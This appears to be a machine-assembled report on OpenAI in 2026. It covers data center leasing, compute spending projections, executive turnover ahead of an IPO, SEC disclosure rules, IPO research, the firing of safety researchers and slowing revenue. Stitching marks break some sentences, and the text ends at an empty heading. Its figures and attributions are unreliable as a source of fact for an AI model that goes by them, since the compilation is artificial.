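OpenAI announced that program, Stargate, in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment company MGX. The partners planned to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. OpenAI planned from the start to rent much of the capacity, although people often describe Stargate as a construction program. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle alone cover 6 gigawatts, most of which was still under development in September 2026, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*.

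OpenAI had also wanted data centers of its own. In its article on the March reorganization, The Information reported that the company had decided to rent more servers from the big cloud providers instead. The Deep Dive links the decision to trouble raising money. OpenAI also gave up a planned expansion of its flagship site in Abilene, Texas. Katti said the company "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", and that it had more than half a dozen sites under development. His answer doesn't explain why OpenAI decided to own less of its data center capacity.

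By July OpenAI was changing its plan again. It had revived internal plans for more control over its data centers and hired the architect of Musk's computing projects, according to 东方财富网's *随着计算力度的提升 OpenAI计划云支出达到7500亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports. The new hire was probably Mayo. OpenAI also announced a campus in Georgia with 3.2 gigawatts of power, enough for about 2.4 million American homes. 信報's *AI丨OpenAI算力開支目標飆升至7500億美元* (2026) puts the total investment at more than $30 billion, with the first few hundred megawatts due in 2028 and construction lasting until 2032. 东方财富网 gives $20 billion, which may be only the part OpenAI had committed so far.

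On August 17, about the time Malone left, OpenAI agreed to lease a campus in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the campus's size as 10 gigawatts, while *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (Bloomberg, 2026) describes up to roughly 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. Both figures could be right if cooling and other equipment use the remaining 2 gigawatts. The first 800 megawatts should come online by 2028.

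Nvidia agreed to back the first phase of the Ohio project with as much as $105 billion. A landlord that borrows to build for OpenAI has to convince its lenders that OpenAI, which loses billions of dollars a year, will keep paying the rent. Nvidia's support makes that easier, and Nvidia benefits because the buildings will house its chips.

By September 2025, OpenAI had planned nearly 7 gigawatts of data center capacity. It later added plans for Georgia, Ohio and a Michigan site of more than one gigawatt. The total came to about 19 gigawatts, almost twice Stargate's original target, though most of this capacity did not exist yet. Katti told Time that "if anything, we should have bought a lot more".

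The Journal's report on Malone's exit also said that OpenAI was reviving projects to lease entire facilities, and that other people were leading them. The Next Web and TechRadar both saw this as a turn from building to leasing, which is true relative to the plans of 2025. But leasing whole facilities gives OpenAI more control over its data centers than renting servers from cloud providers, as it had decided to do in March 2026, so the leases also fit the change reported in July. The word "reviving" implies that OpenAI had considered such leases before and dropped them. Malone may therefore have seen the company abandon projects in his field and later give them to somebody else.

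OpenAI still planned to own data centers. On November 5 it promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*. OpenAI was also responding to local opposition that had made sites harder to find.

### How much OpenAI plans to spend

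Between late 2025 and September 2026, the press reported OpenAI's planned spending on compute as $1.4 trillion, $600 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion. These figures differ mostly because they cover different periods and count different things.

| Date of the figure | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Four years | Planned investment by all the Stargate partners in the United States |
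| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | About eight years | OpenAI's commitments for 30 gigawatts of capacity |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Through 2030 | OpenAI's total spending on compute |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Through 2030 | The same spending after new cloud contracts |
| July 2026, reported in September | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Compute and infrastructure |

The $1.4 trillion is the oldest of OpenAI's own totals and covers the longest period. It is based largely on contracts with suppliers, some of which run past 2030. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, counted $1.15 trillion in such commitments between 2025 and 2035, including $300 billion for Oracle from 2027 to 2031. Some of that total is less firm than the rest, such as the $90 billion for AMD's chips, which he describes as potential revenue.

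In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion through 2030. CGTN (2026) printed this figure next to Altman's $1.4 trillion, but the two may cover different periods. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the British bank HSBC estimated that $792 billion of the spending would fall before the end of 2030 and that the total would not reach $1.4 trillion until 2033. If OpenAI's own timetable was similar, it cut its planned spending through 2030 by about a quarter, not by more than half as the two totals suggest.

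On July 22 the Journal reported that OpenAI's planned cloud spending had risen to $750 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the projections. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026), which reprints the start of the article, attributes the increase to new agreements with cloud providers. OpenAI's deal with Amazon, for example, had grown from $38 billion over seven years to $138 billion over eight. DealBook repeated the $750 billion figure in September, also citing an unnamed source.

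The highest figure through 2030 comes from a presentation, obtained by the Financial Times, that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the presentation counts computing power and infrastructure, while the February target was for compute alone. This may account for some of the difference, and would help explain how OpenAI could have two totals in the same month. Either way, by the summer OpenAI planned to spend roughly as much through 2030 as HSBC had expected before the February cut.

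OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the roughly $36 billion in revenue it expected that year. If the $750 billion covers 2026 to 2030, spending would have to average $175 billion a year over the other four years.

The same presentation nevertheless showed OpenAI burning $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. Stan attributes the decrease to the share of construction that partners finance. OpenAI also expected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from the more than $280 billion it had forecast to investors in February. Leasing spares OpenAI the upfront cost of a building, but the company then owes rent for years, and a forecast that ends in 2030 leaves out the rent due after that.

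## Investor worries and the competing explanations

Within about two weeks in August 2026, the public learned that OpenAI was losing its head of sales, its head of data centers and its former chief operating officer. Such departures can lower a company's listing price. Investors may trust its forecasts less because the managers who must meet them did not make them. They may also suspect that people inside the company know bad news that isn't public.

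The departures were a smaller problem for OpenAI's registration statement. Such a statement needs the signatures of the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the chief accounting officer or controller, and a majority of the directors. Lightcap, Dresser and Malone held none of these posts in August, so OpenAI could keep working on its June filing and update the parts about its management.

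### What OpenAI has to disclose about its managers

The SEC's Regulation S-K requires a prospectus to give the name, age, post and last five years' work of every executive officer. Executive officers include the president, any vice president in charge of a main function such as sales or finance, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. Rajic almost certainly qualifies. A company listing for the first time must also describe employees below that level who contribute significantly to the business, such as sales managers or research scientists, so OpenAI may have to describe its new data center leaders too.

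These biographies cover the current team, so OpenAI does not have to explain in them what happened to Dresser. Readers who see that Rajic started in August 2026 will still guess that he had a predecessor. Dresser or Lightcap could also appear in the section on pay, which covers the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three best-paid other executive officers, plus up to two people who would have been among those three had they still been executive officers at year-end. If OpenAI lists in 2027 on the basis of its 2026 accounts, investors may learn what the two earned and whether they received severance.

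A company must describe the material risks of buying its shares. No rule specifically requires it to discuss its dependence on particular people, but technology companies nearly always list the loss of key staff as a risk. Now that executives have left, OpenAI would be unwise to write only that it "could" lose them. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, partly because Alphabet had allegedly described security problems as only a possibility when it already knew of one.

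Companies that file regular public reports with the SEC must disclose the exit of certain officers on Form 8-K within four business days. OpenAI did not file such reports in August 2026, so newspapers could break the news about Bakalar and Malone weeks or days after they had left.

Even as a listed company, OpenAI would have had to disclose little about these departures. Listed companies must report when their chief executive, president, chief operating, financial or accounting officer, or anyone else named in their pay disclosures leaves the post. OpenAI would have had to report in April that Lightcap was giving up the COO post. It would have had to report Dresser's exit only if she was among its best-paid officers, and almost certainly would not have had to report Malone's. Any report would have had to state only that the officer was leaving and when, not why.

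### What research finds about managers and IPO prices

Finance researchers have two explanations for why good managers might raise the price of an IPO. One is that they run the company better. The other is that investors have some reason to believe a manager with a good reputation, because talking up a bad company would damage it. That reputation matters to senior managers because they deal with banks and investors repeatedly and expect to look for another job one day.

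Chemmanur and Paeglis (2005), in *Management quality, certification, and initial public offerings*, found evidence for both. Companies with better and more reputable managers attracted more institutional investors and better-known underwriters, and paid less to go public. They also lost less to underpricing, which means selling shares for less than they trade for on the first day.

That study excluded venture-backed companies, so it is a poor guide to OpenAI. *The Role of Management Quality in the IPOs of Venture-Backed Entrepreneurial Firms* (Chemmanur, Simonyan and Tehranian, 2012) included them in a sample of 3,240 companies that went public from 1993 to 2004. *The Relationship between Venture Capital Backing and the Top Management Team Quality* (Chemmanur, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) extended the sample to 2012, bringing it to 3,903 American companies, 2,380 of them venture-backed.

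For the larger study, the researchers read the management section of each prospectus and combined eight facts into one score:

- the number of managers at vice president level or above
- how many had an MBA
- how many were certified accountants
- how many had been executives elsewhere
- how many had been partners in law or accounting firms
- how many worked in core areas such as sales, finance or research
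- what the team earned
- how many sat on other companies' boards

Chemmanur and colleagues adjusted the score for the company's size, age and industry, then compared it with the company's valuation at the end of the first trading day, measured as the market value of its assets divided by their book value. Among companies with venture capital, a score one standard deviation higher went with a valuation about 7 percent above the sample average, compared with 3 percent for the others. Successful companies find it easier to hire good managers, which could produce the same pattern, but the result held when the researchers tried to correct for this.

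It would be a mistake to price the departures at seven percent of $852 billion, or about $60 billion. Replacing Dresser with Rajic barely changes the score, because both had been senior executives at large software companies. Leaving the COO post and Simo's post empty lowers it a little by making the team smaller. The average company in the sample also had about six senior managers and two stock analysts following it. Investors rely most on managers' reputations when they know little else about a company, which is hardly the case with OpenAI.

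The score also doesn't include turnover. The researchers had wanted to include how long managers had served, but dropped it because it moved in the opposite direction from the other items. Teams with long service tended to have fewer people with executive experience elsewhere. However, they cite a 2019 study by Liu and Arthurs which found that newly listed companies perform better when their executives have been there longer. Investors therefore seem to value experienced managers even though companies seem to benefit from long-serving ones, and a company that hires experienced outsiders shortly before its IPO can't also have a long-serving team.

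Other research suggests that management turnover before a listing is normal. In *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) followed 50 venture-backed companies from their early business plans to the stock market. The companies' lines of business hardly changed, while their managers changed a great deal. The researchers got similar results for all the companies that went public in 2004. The study favors betting on the horse (the product and its market) over the jockey (the management), as Chicago Booth's *Bet on the Horse* explains.

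Management turnover was higher at companies that had built up assets someone else could take over and use. OpenAI's models and computing contracts are assets of this kind, but a good salesperson's relationships with customers are harder to transfer.

Yan Zhang and Salim Chahine analyzed 1,156 IPOs of venture-backed companies and found that replacing the chief executive before going public can raise both valuation and performance, according to Rice University's *Changing CEO before IPO may raise valuation* (2020). OpenAI kept its chief executive and replaced people below him, so the finding only loosely supports its decision.

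### Who was worried in August

TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) claims most plainly that investors were alarmed, but does not name or quote any. It attributes the idea of an "important warning sign" to "some industry observers".

Jurica Dujmovic, who writes for the investment research firm Weiss Ratings, wrote in *OpenAI's Revolving Door Leadership Leaves Big Questions Ahead of Its IPO* that OpenAI had shown investors would give it almost unlimited capital, but had yet to prove it could turn "its revolving leadership team into a durable public company". Parekh wrote of a "steady exodus of the company's biggest names" in a year that also brought the trial against Musk and a trade-secrets suit involving Apple.

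People who study technology IPOs told Hayden Field of The Verge that changes among top executives before a listing are normal, but that so many exits in such a short time are not, because companies know how bad it looks. Their view is more useful than general alarm because they can compare OpenAI's case with other listings. But they were not investors in OpenAI, and Field could imagine investors being "thrilled" that an engineer like Brockman was taking over operations.

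More is known about what OpenAI's own investors did than about what they thought. Brockman and Friar gave shareholders the July figures on August 14, the day after the news about Dresser. Josh Kushner, whose firm Thrive is a shareholder, had introduced Rajic to the company, so at least one investor helped bring about the change in sales leadership. On August 17, Nvidia, which had committed $30 billion to OpenAI's last funding round, promised to support the Ohio campus with up to $105 billion.

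None of the investors acted as if they wanted to sell their stakes. That is weaker evidence of confidence than it seems, because the companies must have negotiated the Ohio deal for months before Lightcap and Dresser announced anything. Shareholders also have good reason to keep doubts private, since complaining publicly would lower the value of shares they can't easily sell.

### Signs of instability

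The evidence for instability is strongest in sales. Lightcap gave up the COO post in April, and Zoph, Dresser and Voss left or announced their exits between June and August. A company negotiating a large contract with OpenAI since the spring could have seen every senior person it dealt with leave before it signed.

TechCentral.ie reported that critics and former employees described the company as a whole in similar terms, as a "pressure cooker" culture of rapid hiring and firing. It also noted that Altman had not publicly said goodbye to Dresser, while Brockman had publicly thanked departing employees. This could be a sign of bad feeling, or it could simply reflect that Dresser reported to Brockman.

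Turnover can also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. On August 16 Brockman wrote on his blog that the break-in at Hugging Face showed OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that the Preparedness team had changed two weeks earlier, and asks who now estimates those capabilities and whether that person can stop a launch. It acknowledges that the order of events doesn't prove a connection. Two days later, OpenAI said the leaders for each risk reported to Saachi Jain, but didn't say whether Jain could stop a launch.

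OpenAI's revenue rose by a fifth in July, which shows only that the spring reorganizations had not stopped the company from growing. Lightcap and Dresser had not yet announced their exits. Large contracts take months to negotiate, so any damage from the August departures would show up in sales around the end of the year at the earliest.

### A planned renewal under Brockman

This explanation rests mainly on two unnamed sources cited by Axios. One said Brockman hoped his new leadership team would move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in sales to companies. The other spoke of a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership", without naming anyone.

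Brockman was much kinder on the record. He wrote that Dresser had led the sales organization "through a formative period" and that Rajic would turn what OpenAI had learned into "repeatable execution". In effect, he was saying that different stages of a company need different managers, which is the usual argument for replacing people before an IPO. Chemmanur and colleagues cite Chen and others, who found that companies aggressively hire prestigious executives and directors in the year before they list. Rajic, whom OpenAI had ready on the day it announced Dresser's exit, fits that pattern well.

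A plan by Brockman can explain only departures from teams he controlled at the time, which excludes most of the other departures. He took over products temporarily in April and permanently in May, and sales in early July.

| Person | Boss at the time of leaving | Could Brockman's renewal explain the exit? |
|---|---|---|
| Peebles, Weil, Narayanan | Not clear for each; Brockman had only just taken over products | Unlikely |
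| Zoph | Not clear; Brockman did not yet run sales | Unlikely |
| Simo | Altman | No; she left because of her illness |
| Heidecke | Glaese, under Chen | No |
| Lightcap | Altman | Unlikely |
| Dresser | Brockman | Yes |
| Malone | Katti, in Brockman's wider organization | Possibly |

Dresser is the only clear case, and her sales figures do not suggest underperformance unless Brockman was measuring her against Anthropic.

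A second strategic explanation covers more of the early exits. *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article, attributes some departures to health and others to reorganization, as Altman cut expensive side projects to concentrate on revenue. That fits the departure of Peebles, whose video generator OpenAI had dropped. It also implies that Altman and Simo initiated the change and Brockman inherited the result. OpenAI declined to discuss the wider changes with TechCrunch.

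Renewal also carries a risk for people buying shares, because more of the company now depends on Greg Brockman. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the core products, told TechCrunch that he likes to say everyone ultimately reports to Greg. Brockman's record as a manager is mixed. He gave up most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* credits him with essential work on GPT-4 but describes him as a disruptive presence who stirred up internal competition before the crisis of 2023, according to InternetUA.

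### Ordinary turnover under a spotlight

Brockman said on CNBC's *Squawk Box* on Monday, August 17, that the departures were not unusual. He said OpenAI differed from other organizations because it was "so much in the spotlight", and so "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise", according to The Next Web. 정 (2026) repeated the remark nine days later in *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나*, an article about Malone, but Brockman had made it before Malone's exit became public.

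Brockman was right about the scrutiny, since few companies would see national newspapers report that their head of data centers had resigned. But that attention affects how much people write about each exit, not how many executives leave, and Brockman offered no figures on the number of departures.

Short stays in senior technology jobs were not unique to OpenAI. In that morning's newsletter, *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures*, Lazarus (2026) covered Ranju Das first and Dresser second. Das was leaving the clothing company Lululemon after less than a year as its first chief AI and technology officer.

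Google also lost a leader in the week that OpenAI lost Lightcap. Forlini noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was stepping down. Hassabis co-founded the laboratory, so his exit probably matters more to Google's research than any of the August exits does to OpenAI's. It was a single departure, though, and Field speculated that Google might have avoided having Hassabis leave at the same time as Jeff Dean, its longtime chief scientist, because that would have looked bad. OpenAI, by contrast, let two senior executives announce their exits two days apart.

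OpenAI's own history supports Brockman's position somewhat more. After Murati resigned in September 2024, Fortune (2024) wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan staff had used to rally behind Altman a year earlier, was aging poorly. About a week later, investors put money into the company at a valuation of $157 billion, and by March 2026 its valuation was more than five times as high. The loss of OpenAI's chief technology officer, chief scientist and head of research in a single year had cost investors nothing.

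However, they were private investors who could question Altman directly and had often known him for years. Most IPO buyers have only the prospectus and the road show to go by. In addition, the leaders OpenAI lost in 2024 came from research and technology, so the later valuations are weak evidence of how investors react to losing commercial leaders.

### How many senior posts changed hands

Counting can partly settle whether OpenAI's turnover was high. The count below covers the senior posts that were filled on January 31, 2026, and compares who held them then with who held them on August 31. A post counts as having changed hands if someone else held it on the later date or if it was empty.

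Of the ten posts that covered the whole company or a large part of it, four changed hands in seven months: CEO of Applications, chief operating officer, chief revenue officer and chief marketing officer. Altman, Brockman, Friar and Kwon kept their posts, as did Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

The result depends heavily on the list.

| List of posts | Number of posts | Changed hands | Share |
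|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, president, CFO and COO, whose exits a listed company must report | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| The ten senior posts | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| The ten posts and eight team leaders known from press reports | 18 | 12 | 67% |

The eight team leaders ran enterprise sales, data centers, safety systems, ethics, ChatGPT, OpenAI for Science, Sora and the technology for business applications. All eight posts changed hands, but this reflects press coverage more than turnover at OpenAI, because the press rarely names the head of a team until that person leaves or moves. If OpenAI had another 22 leaders at this level and all of them stayed, the overall share of posts that changed hands would fall from 67 percent to 30 percent.

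A list can also draw mostly from one part of the company. Hinchliffe found that almost all the experienced women OpenAI had hired as it built up its commercial side had left, with Friar the obvious exception. A list of the four people in charge of the company and its research (Altman, Brockman, Chen and Pachocki) shows no change.

The result also depends on what counts as a change. Nick Turley had run ChatGPT until the May reorganization, when The Next Web reported that he was moving to another role. His post changed hands, but he stayed at OpenAI. Lightcap and Dresser had promised to help with the handover and may still have been on the payroll on August 31. Counting from the end of April would also halve the result for the ten posts, because Lightcap and Rouch had already given up theirs by then.

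OpenAI's turnover of four in ten senior posts in seven months appears high against a rough estimate from research on other companies about to list. In the sample of Chemmanur and colleagues, managers of venture-backed companies had been at their companies for 4.56 years on average. If managers leave at a steady rate and companies replace them, that means about 22 percent of posts change hands in a year, or 13 percent in seven months. At that rate, one or perhaps two of the ten posts at OpenAI would have changed hands. The coverage that called OpenAI's turnover unusual gave no matching count for Anthropic or Google, and a fair comparison with either is impossible without a dated list of their senior posts.

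The estimate is crude because fast-growing companies keep creating new posts, which shortens the average stay without anybody leaving, while founders who never leave lengthen it. Taken at face value, it gives a chance of only about 3 percent that four or more posts out of ten would change by coincidence. But that calculation treats each exit as a separate event, and these were connected. OpenAI moved Lightcap in the same memo that announced Simo's leave, and the sales organization got a new boss when she didn't return.

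OpenAI's turnover at the top was therefore probably higher than normal, even for a company preparing to list, and Brockman's claim is right only about the attention the turnover received. The count also suggests that much of the turnover came from a single event. That would be less worrying than four executives independently deciding that OpenAI was a bad place to be.

### Health, new ventures and money

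Personal reasons explain much of the turnover. Simo and Rouch left two of the four posts because of illness, which is enough to explain both cases without a theory about strategy or culture. Lightcap wanted to start something new. Only Dresser gave a reason general enough to fit any explanation.

Money is a personal reason that executives are unlikely to mention in a farewell message. Field thought that part of the explanation was "probably just cashing out", since an executive with many stock options can make a lot from an IPO. But the IPO doesn't quite explain the departures, because it was still at least months away and an executive who wants to sell at the IPO does not have to resign first. The tender offer that closed on August 10 is a more plausible explanation.

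Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they don't trade on an exchange and the company usually has to approve the buyer. In a tender offer, the company or a group of investors offers to buy shares at a fixed price for a limited time. Eligible employees decide how many shares to put forward, usually up to a cap, and receive cash when the offer closes. An employee thinking of leaving may well stay until the money arrives and then resign. Lightcap announced his exit on August 11.

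Two former employees told Forlini that many people, including some outside leadership, had made around $10 million from such sales. Forlini thought Lightcap had probably profited too, presumably by much more. Nobody has confirmed that he sold anything. If he did, the tender offer better explains why he could afford to leave in August than why he wanted to.

Vesting, by contrast, gives employees a reason to stay. A company that pays in shares normally hands them over in stages, and employees who leave lose whatever has not yet vested. A typical grant in the technology industry vests over four years, often with a quarter of the shares vesting at the end of the first year and the rest monthly after that.

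An executive with a hypothetical $24 million grant, earned at $500,000 a month, would keep $4 million and give up $20 million if she left after eight months. If the grant had a one-year waiting period, she would get nothing. The next table applies the same terms to five people who left OpenAI. Their actual contracts are not public, and executives often negotiate better terms.

| Person | Time at OpenAI | Share vested with a one-year wait | Share vested without it |
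|---|---|---|---|
| Barret Zoph, second stay | 5 months | 0% | 10% |
| Denise Dresser | 8 months | 0% | 17% |
| Chloé Bakalar | 11 months | 0% | 23% |
| Chris Malone | 17 months | 35% | 35% |
| Brad Lightcap | 8 years | 100% | 100% |

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was dropping the six-month wait before new employees' equity began to vest. If the change applied to executives, the last column is the better guide, and Dresser left with some vested equity.

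Wealth is a plausible motive for Lightcap, whose original shares had vested long ago, and for Achiam, who left after nine years. Former employees normally keep their vested shares, so both could leave before the IPO and still profit from it. Wealth is a poor explanation for Zoph, Dresser, Bakalar and Malone, who under ordinary vesting terms would have given up most of their grants by leaving when they did.

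TechCentral.ie considered Dresser's early exit a particular warning sign because she had potentially forfeited "substantial compensation". This reasoning holds only if she chose to leave. If OpenAI decided to replace her, any shares she forfeited are not evidence of her opinion of the company's prospects, and she may have negotiated a payment to make up for some of them.

The same incentives could produce another round of exits after the listing, because employees can sell their vested shares on the open market once the lock-up ends. Chemmanur and colleagues warn that some of the managers who help a company get a good IPO price may leave soon afterward and take their skills with them. Investors worried about turnover at OpenAI should therefore look at how many of the remaining executives' shares have yet to vest. The pay section of the prospectus will show this for the best-paid executives.

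## Who filled the posts and where the listing stood by December 2026

Brad Lightcap wrote in his farewell post, quoted by The Next Web, that he would have "more to share soon" about what he was starting. Nearly four months later, no press report had named the venture or described its business. His last day at OpenAI is not public, but he had promised to stay for a few weeks, so he probably left in late August or September.

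No one has reported a new job for Denise Dresser or Chris Malone either. Dresser had said she was leaving for "other opportunities". People who resign for a particular job usually start it within a few months, so the lack of a reported job fits slightly better with the account that OpenAI decided to replace her. But she may be taking time off, and so may Malone.

### The leavers who founded companies

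Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science until April, launched Warp Sciences on October 22 with $215 million from investors, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*. The venture capital firm Lightspeed led the round, which valued the company at $865 million including the new money, so the investors bought about a quarter of it.

Once researchers have found a promising molecule, chemists often make hundreds or thousands of versions of it to improve its effect and reduce side effects. Drugmakers have long sent this work to Chinese firms, mainly WuXi AppTec, because those firms are cheaper and faster. Weil wants Warp to do it in the United States in a fully automated laboratory. The company does not look for new drugs itself. His team of about 20 has already bought robotic arms and AI chips. Warp's chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing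 gloves during experiments, which will produce data for training the company's own models.

Weil told Bloomberg that AI had not yet changed this field as it had changed programming and mathematics, because the models need experimental data. That would be a good reason to start a laboratory rather than stay at a company focused on coding and office work. He also seems to have left on good terms, since Sarah Friar has invested in Warp.

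Miles Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was also leaving to found an AI drug discovery company. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he was in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation. The startup had neither a name nor a product. The talks could still fail, but the proposed valuation shows how much investors were prepared to pay for somebody from OpenAI, which gave its staff a strong reason to leave whatever they thought of the management.

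### Rajic's first hires

Dali Rajic started as chief revenue officer on August 24. His first major hire was Brian McCarthy, whom OpenAI appointed vice president of worldwide sales in September, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*. McCarthy had led sales at the coding tool company Cursor and had moved to SpaceX only in August, when SpaceX bought Cursor.

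McCarthy's post was new, so he did not replace Kaylin Voss, who had gone back to Salesforce. OpenAI said he would help Rajic build the sales team and speed up growth in enterprise sales, including abroad. Rajic planned to spend much of his time visiting customers, as Dresser had, and McCarthy could run the team while he was away.

A source told Forlini that Rajic had also recruited two executives from the data company Snowflake. Mark Fleming ran its enterprise sales, and Jaime Patel led the engineers who support those sales in North America. Neither immediately replied to a request for comment.

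McCarthy had reported to Rajic at AppDynamics in 2017 and 2018. New heads of sales often bring in people they have worked with before. This saves time because they already share a method, but it also makes the team more dependent on one person. Another source wondered in August whether Rajic would still be at OpenAI in 12 or 18 months, or would "burn out like so many other people".

### Communications and the posts that stayed empty

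OpenAI took ten months to replace Hannah Wong, its chief communications officer, who had left in January. On November 3 it announced that Jill Hazelbaker would join from Uber as chief corporate affairs officer. She had spent 11 years at Uber, most recently as president, and had earlier worked for Google and Snap.

OpenAI had offered Hazelbaker the job in the spring, but she turned it down. Sources cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* suspected that she declined because of her close relationship with Uber's chief executive, her wish to stay on the East Coast for her family, and her already high salary. OpenAI then hired a recruiting firm to help with the search, while Chris Lehane ran the team. In September the company said it was not rushing. Hazelbaker will stay on the East Coast and spend some of her time in San Francisco, so OpenAI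 evidently compromised on location. Its pay offer is not public.

The communications post was vacant during the Hugging Face incident, the August exits and a growing public backlash against data centers. Hazelbaker was due to start in early December and report to Greg Brockman, adding communications to his oversight of products, sales and infrastructure.

OpenAI also took on Dan Driscoll, who had become US Army secretary in 2025, as a senior counselor. He did not replace any of the executives who had left.

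| Post | Previous holder | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief revenue officer | Denise Dresser | Dali Rajic |
| Vice president of worldwide sales | New post | Brian McCarthy |
| Head of communications | Hannah Wong, until January | Jill Hazelbaker, due to start that month |
| Chief operating officer | Brad Lightcap, until April | No appointment reported |
| CEO of AGI Deployment | Fidji Simo, until July | No appointment reported |
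| Head of ethics | Chloé Bakalar, until July | No appointment reported |
| Head of data centers | Chris Malone, until August | Three executives share the work |

The coverage of the autumn appointments mentions neither a new chief operating officer nor a successor to Simo. Brockman was already doing most of both jobs, so OpenAI may not have been looking for anyone.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI also lost more safety staff, this time in an open dispute. On October 9 it announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information.

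The three reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they worried that the way OpenAI had communicated their dismissal was discouraging colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

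Both sides could be describing the same events, since a researcher can share more with an outside evaluator than company rules permit and do so out of concern about safety. Outsiders can't tell whether dismissal was reasonable without knowing what information the three passed on and what the rules said.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

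None of the four people who left safety and ethics posts in July had criticized OpenAI in public. Robinson and the three researchers did, which makes it harder to attribute all the safety departures to new bosses and better offers, though their criticism doesn't show that those who left in July had the same complaints. The October dispute may matter more to the listing than the departure of a sales chief, because former employees were now publicly disputing how OpenAI handled risks that its prospectus has to describe.

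### Revenue after August

OpenAI's revenue run rate kept growing after the August exits, then leveled off. It had just passed $40 billion in mid-August. Friar said in a November interview that it was close to $50 billion by the end of September. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

Forlini (2026) summarized the Journal's report on December 4 in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The headline understates the problem because it implies that revenue was still growing, when OpenAI's run rate had hardly moved in two months.

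The figure was also about 20 percent below OpenAI's internal plan, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. In October the press reported that the company expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reporting. To reach $70 billion from $50 billion, OpenAI would have had to grow by 40 percent in December alone, twice its growth in July.

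A run rate is a rough measure, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company adds up what it earns from active subscriptions and estimates a year of usage fees from recent data. Unusually heavy use in one month could therefore raise the September figure and make the following months look worse.

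OpenAI did not deny that growth had stalled. A spokesperson said that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that the company saw new business in cybersecurity. The third quarter came before the slowdown. Huxiu notes that advertising had grown from a run rate of $2 billion to $3 billion, but that this is only about 6 percent of the total.

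On December 2 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users, twice the number it had reported in March, though the two counts may not cover the same plans. A few days later PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted employees to focus on raising short-term revenue rather than gaining users. This was a big change from 2025, which the company had spent trying to reach a billion weekly users.

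OpenAI also now expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it had forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last about three years at the 2027 rate if all of it was cash.

The news also hurt other companies' shares. On December 4, Nvidia fell by almost 8 percent and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell by 12 percent. *“钱”途未卜？* (卓 and 陈, 2026) attributes the wider fall in technology shares to both OpenAI's slowdown and a hostile Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive the day before, so it is unclear how much of the loss was due to OpenAI.

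### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's price

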